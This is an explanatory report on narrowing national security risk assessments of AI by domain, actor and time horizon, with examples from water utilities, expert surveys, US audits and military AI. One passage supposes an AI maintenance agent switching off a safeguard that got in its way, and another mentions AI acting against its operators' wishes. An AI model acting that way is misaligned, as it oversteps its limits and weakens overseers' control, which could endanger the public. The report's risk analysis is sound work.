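# Narrowing National Security Risk Assessments of AI by Domain, Actor and Time Horizon

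## What a national security risk assessment of AI has to say

A national security risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a reasoned judgement of how likely AI is to contribute to a specific harm to a country, and how bad that harm would be. Governments and companies make these assessments to help them decide, for example, which defences to pay for, whether to release a new AI model, or what emergency services should rehearse.

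An assessment may draw on forecasts of AI progress and tests of particular models, but it is different from both. A test can show that a model writes working attack code, but not who would use that code, against what, or whether they could have carried out the attack without it.

### Who makes assessments, and for which decisions

Intelligence agencies write the broadest risk assessments. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its Annual Threat Assessment. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists the intended readers as the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) explains that the assessment looks about a year ahead and treats AI as one of several technological challenges.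 Even an assessment this broad is selective in what it covers. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies discussed AI in combat and in economic competition but left out disinformation.

Cyber agencies write for the people who run networks, often to inform decisions about patching, the repair of known software flaws. For example, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warns that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can discover software flaws, which attackers can then exploit faster and at greater scale. This gives network managers a reason to patch sooner.

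Civil-contingency offices plan for emergencies of every kind. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal National Security Risk Assessment, and its main readers are people who prepare businesses and voluntary organisations for disruption. Local bodies adapt the national assessment to their areas. Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*, for instance, applies London's risks to one borough. Planners at this level care more about an attack's consequences than how it began. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, whatever their cause.

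AI developers mainly have to decide whether to release a model and to whom, and that decision depends on what the model itself adds to the risk. Government AI institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, work on the same question from outside the companies. Defence ministries have to judge the AI they intend to buy and field. One assessment will rarely serve all of these readers, which is why *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to begin by identifying the decision that depends on their work.

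### Risk and its parts

The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, judged by its likelihood and consequences. Analysts commonly break a risk down further into threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, applies that scheme to AI.

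Threat concerns who might act, why, and with what means. Vulnerability is where the target is weak, which in the briefing includes poor oversight and careless adoption of AI as well as technical flaws. Consequence is the harm that follows if the act succeeds, including how far it spreads and how long it lasts. In the briefing's cyber example, AI shortens the steps from scouting a network to writing the code that breaks into it, so people who already meant harm become more capable (threat). They can exploit complex digital systems and staff who fall for tailored messages (vulnerability). A limited break-in may then disrupt other systems that depend on the one breached (consequence).

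DHS gave two of these terms a form that analysts can estimate. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that someone attempts it, and vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. A simple version of the calculation is then:

likelihood of an attempt × likelihood of success if attempted × harm if it succeeds

AI can raise any of the three terms that analysts multiply to estimate risk, which are threat, vulnerability and consequence. Multiplying them can give misleading results if analysts treat them as independent. Attackers choose their targets, often because success looks easy or the damage would be large, and they adapt to defences. DHS called this adaptation threat shifting. For example, barriers around one building may send the attacker to the building next door. A utility that improves its security may therefore lower its own risk by more than it lowers the country's.

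Domain, actor and time horizon define what an assessment covers. The domain is the area in which AI is applied or does harm, such as cyber operations or biological weapons. The actor is the person, group, state or AI system whose actions cause the harm. Analysts describe actors by their intent, skill, resources and access. The time horizon is the period for which the judgement holds. A scenario combines these into a course of events, with a target, a method and a result, that is specific enough to estimate its risk or plan for it.

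Uplift is what AI adds to an actor's ability, compared with what the same actor could do without it. It is easy to overstate, because an attacker who used AI might have done just as well with a search engine and a few more weeks. A case from Mexico shows what evidence of uplift can look like. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security firm Dragos analysed more than 350 files connected with the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology, the computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Anthropic's model Claude nevertheless identified a server linking the office network to the industrial side as a valuable target. An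 automated attempt to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

The techniques were publicly known. AI supplied speed and some specialist understanding that the attacker apparently lacked. This is fairly good evidence of uplift in finding a route towards industrial controls, but little evidence of whether AI gives uplift in stopping the water, since the attacker never got that far.

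### Whose AI, and who is in control of it

The Mexican case involved an adversary using AI, which is what most people picture when they hear of a national security risk from AI. The two other objects of assessment are AI that a government itself uses and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes.

An adversary's use of AI changes the threat. The assessor asks what AI lets the adversary do, and the usual response is better defences or tighter limits on access to models.

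A government's use of AI may make it vulnerable, because the technology can fail by accident or an enemy can interfere with it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the growing use of AI in the country's critical infrastructure almost certainly gives adversaries more to attack. Elluru, Howell and Garris (2023), in *National Security Addition to the NIST AI RMF Playbook*, proposed questions for organisations in this position. They wanted organisations to record the specific ways an adversary might exploit or disrupt a system, and suggested narrowing the settings in which it operates, with both procurement staff and national security experts taking part. The buyer can largely carry out these remedies itself, which is seldom possible when the risk comes from an adversary's AI.

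An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes fits the older vocabulary less well. DHS defined an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, which excludes software pursuing a course that nobody intended. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing includes an autonomous AI system as a possible actor, alongside a human and a human working with AI. Official practice still lags behind. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether the next UK register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. In the UK, chronic risks are long-term pressures such as climate change, which the government assesses by a separate method from sudden emergencies.

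All three kinds of risk can arise in the same place. At a water utility, criminals might use a model to break into the network, the utility's own AI software might misread a sensor and add too much chlorine, or an AI agent used to maintain its computers might switch off a safeguard that got in the way of its task. The first risk calls for network defences, the second for testing and manual checks, and the third for limits on what the agent can access. An assessment of "AI risk to water" that did not separate them would be hard to act on.

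### Narrowing one sentence

Many official documents contain a sentence like "AI could enable attacks on critical infrastructure." The claim is very probably true, but Canada alone counts ten critical infrastructure sectors, from finance to food, and the claim gives no one in any of them a reason to choose one action over another. It is also hard to imagine an event that would prove it wrong.

The first detail to add is the domain, as in *AI could enable cyberattacks on water utilities.* Naming the sector identifies an official with a budget, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for the water sector's cybersecurity in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports of attacks on water systems in at least seven states that month. It also explains why a plan for electricity would not transfer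 well to water. Local power networks connect to a larger grid, so one attack could affect several states. Water systems generally stand alone, so the harm stays within one community, though that community sometimes has millions of people.

An assessment that names a sector also makes its weak points easier to identify. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk cybersecurity flaws in 97 of them, which together serve about 26.6 million people. A funding body can start with those 97. A utility can patch its internet-facing systems and write security requirements into its supplier contracts, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends in its own assessment of threats to water systems. Tisdale (2026), in testimony to a congressional subcommittee, called for an annual ODNI assessment devoted to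 water.

The assessment must also name the actor, as in *Skilled criminal groups could use AI to attack water utilities.* The Canadian centre judged financially motivated criminals to be the most likely cyber threat to water systems. It thought that states had almost certainly gained hidden access to Canadian systems already, but would probably disrupt them only in a crisis or conflict. The two threats therefore call for different preparations. Against a state, a government might watch for rising tension and rely on deterrence. In April 2026, the EPA, the FBI and other agencies jointly described attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups on US water systems (EPA, 2026), and the diplomatic setting matters a good deal for threats like these. Criminals want a ransom, so backups that let a utility recover without paying reduce their leverage whatever the international situation.

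Ransomware is a form of extortion, but WaterISAC (2026), the water sector's body for sharing security information, argued that it is also a national security matter because it can undermine a country's ability to function and protect its population. This argument is stronger for attacks that affect the water supply than for those that affect only billing.

The actor determines which of a model's abilities an AI developer should test. Gekker and colleagues considered an attacker who works as a software developer at the infrastructure itself. A model's general programming skill matters little in this case, because the attacker already has that skill. They focused instead on whether the model could write code that moves from one computer to another inside a network. As a possible danger threshold, they proposed that the code do this and cause damage in 10% of attempts. Skilled criminals would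 call for a different test. They can already break into office networks, but many of them probably lack knowledge of industrial controls, so a developer should test before release whether the model helps them with that.

The assessment also has to state a time horizon, as in *Within two years, skilled criminal groups could use AI to attack water utilities.* The UK government assesses the malicious risks in its register over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five, because malicious threats change more quickly. A two-year judgement made in December 2026 runs until December 2028, and a manager can use that date to work out which protective measures will be ready in time. Changing default passwords and taking control equipment off the public internet will be, but replacing every old controller in a large plant may well take longer, in which case the utility needs some way to shield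 the old ones. The date also shows when the judgement expires. US law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to review their own risk assessments every five years, so a utility that finished one in 2025 would not have to review it until 2030, after the two-year judgement had expired.

The result is added last, and it begins to turn the sentence into a scenario: *Within two years, skilled criminal groups could use AI to carry out an attack that halts a regional water utility.* The word "halts" excludes many attacks that only disrupt operations. According to the Canadian centre, ransomware disrupted water treatment in California, Nevada and Maine in 2021 and in Kansas in 2024, but staff kept the service going by running the equipment by hand. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described another attack in which a utility had to stop pumping temporarily at one station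 and operate manually. None of these attacks caused a regional shutdown. The new UK register includes a scenario close to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attacker planting destructive software in a water company's control systems, which leaves the company unable to monitor or control its equipment and takes several months to recover from.

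An emergency planner can use this level of detail. The UK guide warns that the usual response may not cope if an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks or months, and that planners might have to consider moving people to places with water. Hospitals and care homes would depend on tankers and bottled supplies. The same detail also suggests that manual operation is a cheap form of protection. In testimony to Congress, Virginia Wright urged the EPA to encourage utilities to prepare for manual operation in advance, because it reduces the impact of an attack. If a utility's staff can still run the pumps by hand, a break-in may not cause a shutdown.

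The sentence still contains the word "could". To replace it, analysts have to estimate how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, with and without AI. That estimate is only as good as the choices made before it, so analysts usually make them in a set order. They choose the domain first because it determines which experts and records are relevant, then the actor, then the time horizon, over which the actor's abilities may change. They then write a scenario that ties these to a target and a result, which gives them something definite to estimate. Finally, they combine the narrow assessments by setting them side by side because, as the Federation of American Scientists' briefing argues, risks from AI cut across the sectors into which governments divide their work.

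## Why a list of AI risks is not enough

Many organisations begin an assessment with a list of AI risks, and many such lists exist. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database that collects risks from these lists, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers sorted most of the risks into 24 categories, ranging from unfair discrimination to weapons development.

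A list like this can remind an official of a risk they had overlooked, but it rarely helps them decide which risk to deal with first, or how. This is largely because of how the entries are worded. The repository contains good examples of the problem because it draws on many sources.

### Problems with the entries

Entries often overlap. One of the repository's categories, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers people who use AI to cause mass harm. Another, "dangerous capabilities", covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or a system acting against human wishes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who asked experts to rate these categories in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. An official who added the risks from the two categories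 together would count the same attack twice.

Lists also mix causes with harms. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The race does harm only through what follows from it, which can include a cyberattack, and cyberattacks have their own entry. "Governance failure", meaning rules that fail to keep up with the technology, is a step further back in the chain of causes. Ranking either of these against cyberattacks compares a cause with one of its possible effects.

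Many entries leave out who would cause the harm. As Saeri and colleagues note, "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool. A defence ministry might prepare for the state programme, while the police and AI developers are better placed to stop the lone person. Some of the original sources are vaguer still. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, but for 21% of the coded risks neither answer fitted, because the source either attributed the risk to the interaction between the two or left the cause unclear.

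The repository also doesn't date the risks. It records only whether a risk arises before or after an AI system goes into use, and for a quarter of the coded risks even that was unclear or the risk covered both periods. The category "loss of human agency", for example, covers people who hand important decisions to AI and may end up disempowered. That could describe a student this year or a whole society in 2080, so a reader can't tell from the category when to act or when to check whether the concern was justified.

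Some entries are so broad that no evidence could count against them. "False or misleading information" covers AI systems that spread errors and lead people to believe them. This has happened and will keep happening, but an official needs to know how often and with what result. The repository's entries include no estimates of likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for other researchers to supply the estimates.

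An entry may also leave unclear what should be done and who should do it. One framework in the repository listed "Governance - Regulation" as a risk without explaining how regulation was a risk. A minister reading this could not tell whether the country needed more rules or fewer. Slattery and colleagues discarded the entry, along with others that did not fit their definition of a risk. They also found some descriptions too broad to classify, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

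Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that the usual categories of catastrophic risk are fairly subjective, and that writers seldom explain step by step how an AI system would lead to the harm. Chin instead describes each risk by seven attributes, such as whether someone intends the harm, and links these attributes to measures against it. If the harm is intentional, for example, a developer can check who its customers are, and if it is accidental, investigators can study the causes of past failures. Chin also maps the path to harm. For a biological weapon, the path runs from a model with the relevant knowledge, through the release of a biological agent, to mass casualties.

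A path is more useful than a category because someone could intervene at each step. However, Chin's attributes are still open to dispute. Chin classes the effects of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, but an epidemic can spread beyond them. Chin gives the actor in that entry only as "humans", so an assessor would still have to decide which humans and over what time horizon.

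### Seventeen assessments with no level of risk

Dividing a list among the people responsible for each area can make it more practical. The US government tried this in October 2023, when an executive order gave the federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of the country's 16 sectors and one for elections.

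The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, sent the agencies a template and three categories of risk to work from: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the 17 assessments in December 2024. It used federal guidance to select six activities that a sound assessment should include, and found that none of the assessments fully covered all six.

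| Activity | Fully covered (of 17) | What GAO found in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two covered it in part |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None fell short |
| Identify potential risks, including threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact | 0 | Sixteen covered it in part and one not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
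| Identify measures to reduce risk | 16 | One did not cover it |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | Seven covered it in part and ten not at all |

All the agencies identified uses of AI, and together they found more than 150 beneficial ones. Almost all the assessments included protective measures, such as testing AI systems before use and keeping a way to shut them down. But only one of the 17 assessments estimated the likelihood of any risk, and no agency fully connected its measures to its risks. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. GAO thought the missing estimates contributed to the poor match between measures and risks, since an agency that has not judged the size of its risks has little basis for choosing measures to address them.

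These assessments were already narrower than a general list of AI risks, since each covered one sector and had a responsible agency. The audit therefore suggests that dividing the work by sector is not enough, though other problems may also have contributed to the results. Agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on a fast-changing technology. CISA's template also omitted likelihood, so agencies that followed it closely would have omitted it too.

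More time and a better template would probably have helped, but a whole sector is still too broad for a single estimate of likelihood. "AI risk in the energy sector" could mean that a foreign state breaks into a control room, that a criminal tricks the billing department, or that a model forecasts demand incorrectly. As in the water example, the agencies first needed to choose an actor, a method and a period. GAO's list of activities did not explicitly include choosing a period.

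DHS has made limited progress since. CISA revised its template in August 2024 and encouraged agencies to use percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the new version still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. GAO still listed the recommendation as open as of February 2026. DHS said a wider review of infrastructure policy had paused the work, and it pushed the estimated completion date back two years to March 31, 2027.

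Other changes at DHS do not fill this gap. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported in July that the department wanted to replace a framework that the administration had eliminated in 2025. The proposal was for infrastructure security in general, not the guidance on AI risk that GAO had requested. In September, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) quoted CISA's acting chief as wanting people who "can pivot from day to day". Generalists may be easier to move around in a crisis, but they are less likely to know how a particular kind of plant fails. CISA was also absent from a new White House task force on AI. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

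### What a decision-maker can do with a ranking

If a list lacks estimates, researchers can ask experts to supply them. Saeri and colleagues, some of whom also built the repository, did this between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts rated severity only for categories they knew about, so the number of experts per category ranged from 34 to 163.

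For each category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts first estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks. Their average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 categories. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by "weapons and cyberattacks" at 21%. When the experts assumed practical and affordable protections, five categories stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

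These figures are high. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. A minister could reasonably cite the study to argue for a larger total budget for AI risk, but it would be much less help in deciding how to divide that budget.

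The ranking barely separates the top five risk categories, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The order also depends on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them, "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth, although it had come twentieth for severity. They suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture, or reacting to prominent risks outside their own field.

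The definition of catastrophe also combines events that call for very different preparations. A million deaths would overwhelm hospitals, while a loss of $100 billion might injure nobody and fall mainly on banks and insurers. Two experts who both answered 20% may have had different events in mind. The scale also has no level for some losses, such as one of $50 billion. Early testers thought the original financial threshold of $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion but did not extend the level below.

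Because the categories overlap, nobody can combine their probabilities with confidence. Suppose each of the 18 categories had a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the categories were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same event. The ratings are compatible with both figures, and a government would plan very differently for each. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate ratings.

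The researchers also did not ask which protective measures would work or what they would cost. The experts considered a future with "pragmatic" protections, but the description was brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies. A minister with a limited budget cannot tell from the ranking when it might be better to address a moderate risk that is cheap to reduce than a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

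Still, the study is much closer to an assessment than the repository is. It has a fixed horizon, so readers can revisit its judgements in 2030. The experts also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

But these groupings are broad. "National security" in the study means the armed forces. Water utilities share a sector with shops, warehouses and transport companies, so the sector's rating is of little use to a water regulator. The researchers accepted broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts, who already had to rate severity, vulnerability and responsibility. They suggest that later work examine the highest-ranked categories in more detail.

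### What lists are good for

The best argument for lists is that people overlook risks. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they collected covered, on average, only 8 of the 24 categories, and just 7% mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting with one another. An agency that began with a single narrow scenario might never consider such interactions, however carefully it studied that scenario. Even CISA's short list of three categories had some value, because it prompted agencies to think about failures of their own AI as well as attacks by other people.

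Lists can also give people a shared vocabulary. One writer uses "privacy risk" to mean a model leaking personal details from its training data, while another uses it to mean government surveillance. Two departments could agree to work on privacy and then discover months later that they had meant different things. Agreed definitions make this less likely and let researchers compare findings from different countries and sectors.

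A list can be useful as a first screen. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 categories as a checklist for developers reviewing a design and as a structure for audits. A water regulator could go through the categories in an afternoon, set aside those with little connection to water, such as the devaluation of creative work, and keep perhaps five or six for closer study.

A list gives only partial protection against omissions. The repository collects risks that others have already written down, so a danger that none of them thought of will be missing. Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks that dealt with a single sector, and they advise readers with a narrow interest to consult those as well. The number of times a risk appears does not measure how serious it is. For example, only 3% of the frameworks covered AI welfare, which may reflect how new the subject is.

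A list of AI risks is most useful at the start of an assessment, when the assessor is deciding what to examine. For each entry, the assessor can write a specific risk statement or record a reason for setting the entry aside. At the end, the assessor can use the list again to check for gaps between the narrow assessments.

### A test for a risk statement

Seven questions can show whether a statement about AI risk is specific enough to use: who would act, with what, against what, by when, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what would change the judgement. The table applies them to the "weapons and cyberattacks" category, as the experts rated it, and to the earlier example of an attack on a water utility.

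| Question | "Weapons and cyberattacks" | Attack on a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Anyone who uses AI as a weapon, from a lone person to a state | Skilled criminal groups |
| With what? | Any AI system | A frontier model that helps them understand industrial controls |
| Against what? | Not stated | The control systems of a regional water utility |
| By when? | September 2030 | December 2028 |
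| How likely? | 21% chance of catastrophe without new protections | Not yet estimated |
| How bad? | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or a comparable intangible harm | The utility stops supplying water, for a period still to be specified |
| What would change the judgement? | Not stated | Criminals use AI to take over a utility's controls, or utilities show that they can run their pumps by hand |

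The narrower statement about water still lacks a probability, whereas the experts gave one for their category. But analysts can work on estimating one because they know which event it would describe.

The last question is probably the easiest for assessors to neglect. The answer should be an indicator, an observable event or measurement that the assessor names in advance as a reason to revise the judgement. In the Mexican case, AI identified a route towards a water utility's industrial controls, but the attempt to get in failed. An assessor who had already chosen "an attacker without specialist knowledge uses AI to gain control of the equipment" as an indicator would know that this case came close but did not meet it. Without an indicator, readers could take the same case as proof either that the danger had arrived or that the defences worked.

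## Choosing the domain and the use of AI to be assessed

The domain in the water example came from the government's list of infrastructure sectors. An assessor could also have started from a method of attack, a service essential to the country, or a task that soldiers or officials use AI to perform. The starting point affects which risks the assessor is likely to notice.

### Four ways to divide the field

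Cyber defenders often divide risks by type of attack. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a database, ATLAS, of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending this work to attacks that people carry out with AI. Dividing risks this way shows where one defence would protect many victims. If criminals use AI to write convincing messages to the staff of hospitals, banks and utilities, the same filters and training may help all three. But the approach reveals little about the victims, and the same break-in might cost a shop a day's sales but stop a hospital from treating emergencies. Ee and colleagues also acknowledge that it covers only adversaries, so an assessor who relied on it alone would miss AI that fails by accident.

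Dividing by infrastructure sector, as in the water example, starts with who would be harmed and usually identifies a responsible agency. It works less well for things that sectors share. If hospitals, banks and ports all rent computing from the same cloud provider, an attack on that provider would affect all of them, but each sector's assessor might assume that someone else is assessing that risk.

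Critical national functions are services, such as water supply, whose loss would seriously weaken a country's security, economy or public health. An assessor who starts from water supply has to include the chemicals, electricity and communications it relies on, even though other sectors provide them. Ee and colleagues recommended that CISA assess how frontier AI affects the ten most vulnerable functions in the United States, and repeat the assessment at least every one to two years. However, several agencies and many companies may share a function, so it can be hard to find anyone with the budget to act. Harms that interrupt no service, such as the theft of military plans, also fit poorly into this approach.

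Armed forces can divide their uses of AI by task, such as logistics, intelligence analysis or target recognition. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by that February. Dividing them by task shows which decision depends on the AI's output, and therefore what harm an error might cause. It can also hide the use of one model for several tasks, where a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

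A sector or function is usually the better starting point for assessing an adversary's AI, because the defences belong to whoever runs the target. But the task is a better starting point for a government's own AI, because the government can change how it carries out the task. The assessor can then use one of the other divisions as a check. For example, an assessor who has chosen the water sector can go through the types of attack and ask which would reach a water utility through a supplier.

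### What limits harm in four domains

Before setting a domain's boundaries, an assessor needs to know what stops the harm from happening more often now, and whether AI weakens that obstacle. The answer differs greatly between the four areas that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) covers: cyber operations, biological threats, nuclear risk and military uses of AI. The study draws on workshops about these areas, which more than 300 people attended.

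| Domain | What limits harm today | What AI may change | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Attackers' time and skill, and defenders' ability to notice and repair | How fast and how often people can attack, and how much they need to know | Repeatable tests and many real incidents |
| Biological weapons | Practical laboratory skill, equipment and materials | Access to expert knowledge and help with problems | Laboratory studies and very few real cases |
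| Nuclear command and warning | Independent sensors, human judgement and the few minutes available | The speed of analysis, and how convincing a mistaken reading looks | Exercises, simulations and past false alarms |
| Military decision support | The quality of the data and people's readiness to question the output | The number and pace of recommendations | Trials with operators and records of use |

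Cyber operations are the easiest of the four to measure, because a model can attempt an attack on a test network thousands of times without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two models released soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

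These tests measure skill, which is only one of the things that limit harm. AISI also ran simulated attacks on small company networks, and a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But the networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after a break-in than of whether a well-run organisation would notice and stop it. The tests were also nearing the limit of what they could measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has had to build harder and harder tests since 2023.

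Much of the difficulty in making biological weapons lies in the physical work. Someone with complete and correct instructions still needs suitable materials, equipment and practical skill with living organisms. AI can supply knowledge quickly, but its effect on the physical work is harder to judge, and researchers have to measure it in a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a system that helps a scientist analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. An assessor should include the companies that sell materials and laboratory services in the domain, because their checks on customers can prevent harm even if a model's safeguards fail.

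In nuclear warning, leaders may misread a situation when they have only minutes to decide. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles than the handful reported. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. AI might give such an officer more time by quickly comparing data from several sensors. It might also present a wrong reading so fluently that the officer is less likely to doubt it. Testing can't show which effect would be larger, because no country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train and test a warning model largely on simulations, which may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

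Military decision support covers AI that finds, sorts or recommends things for people to act on. The Pentagon's Maven project, for example, detects and labels objects in images and video, and GAO explains that it directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Users need to trust such a system enough to benefit from it, but not so much that they stop checking its output. Poor data makes this harder, because a model that learned to recognise vehicles in a desert may do worse in a snowy town, and the analyst may have no way to tell when it does. Even a good system can weaken human checking by producing more recommendations than the staff have time to examine.

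Cyber tests produce clear trends every few months, while a year may pass without any new information about nuclear warning. A government that divided its attention according to the amount of evidence would focus mostly on cyber operations, whether or not they were its largest risk. This is a good reason to choose the domains before collecting the evidence.

### When the government is the user

Governments are rapidly expanding their use of AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Many of these products are general-purpose models, so staff in different offices may use the same model for very different work.

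An armed force might use the same model to plan supply deliveries, suggest targets from drone images, and summarise data from missile-warning sensors. The risk would differ greatly between these uses, even though the model's general test scores would be the same.

In logistics, most errors waste money or time. If the model orders the wrong spare parts, staff at the depot will probably notice and can correct the order. An error could still be serious if it left troops short of ammunition during a battle. In targeting, an error can kill civilians or friendly soldiers. In nuclear warning, a false alarm might contribute to a nuclear war, and a missed attack could leave leaders without time to respond.

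How much an error rate matters depends on the use. Suppose the model handles 1,000 records a day and misreads one harmless record in every 100,000, or about one every 100 days. A logistics office would be very happy with that error rate, but a warning centre would face three or four false reports of an attack every year. Because real attacks are so rare, nearly all of the centre's alarms would be false.

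The importance of reliability also depends on whether an adversary or the government is using the AI. A criminal whose model breaks into a network in six attempts out of ten has a powerful tool, because he can usually try again. A warning system that was right six times out of ten would do more harm than good. One success may therefore be enough to show that an adversary's AI is dangerous, but a government needs a long record with very few failures before it relies on its own.

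Human checks also differ between the three uses. A logistics planner may have a day to compare the model's plan with the stock records. An analyst reviewing a suggested target may have minutes, and a warning officer may have less. Official policies tend to describe these checks in general terms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the UK requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". These phrases are too general for an assessment, which needs to establish who checks the output, how long they have, what they can see besides the model's answer, and whether they can refuse without being punished for the delay.

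Several checks may give little more protection than one. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. The break-up and the fall defeated three of its four safety mechanisms, and only a single switch prevented an explosion. Human checks can fail together in a similar way. If an analyst and a commander both rely on one model's summary of an image, the commander's approval adds little protection against a mistake in that summary.

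The uses of AI whose errors would do the most harm are not always the most exposed to attack. An enemy has a strong reason to mislead a targeting model and can do so with decoys or camouflage, without touching a computer. A warning system may sit on an isolated network that is hard to reach. Logistics software often connects to many commercial suppliers, which gives an attacker more ways in, and its data can reveal where forces plan to go. A use whose errors would do little harm may therefore still need strong protection against spies.

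Uses that sound administrative can carry similar risks. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon would test AI in its process for classifying information. A model that marks a secret document as harmless could expose an operation, and it might be months before anyone found out. "Back-office AI" would therefore be too broad a domain for a risk assessment, since it would group this use with booking travel.

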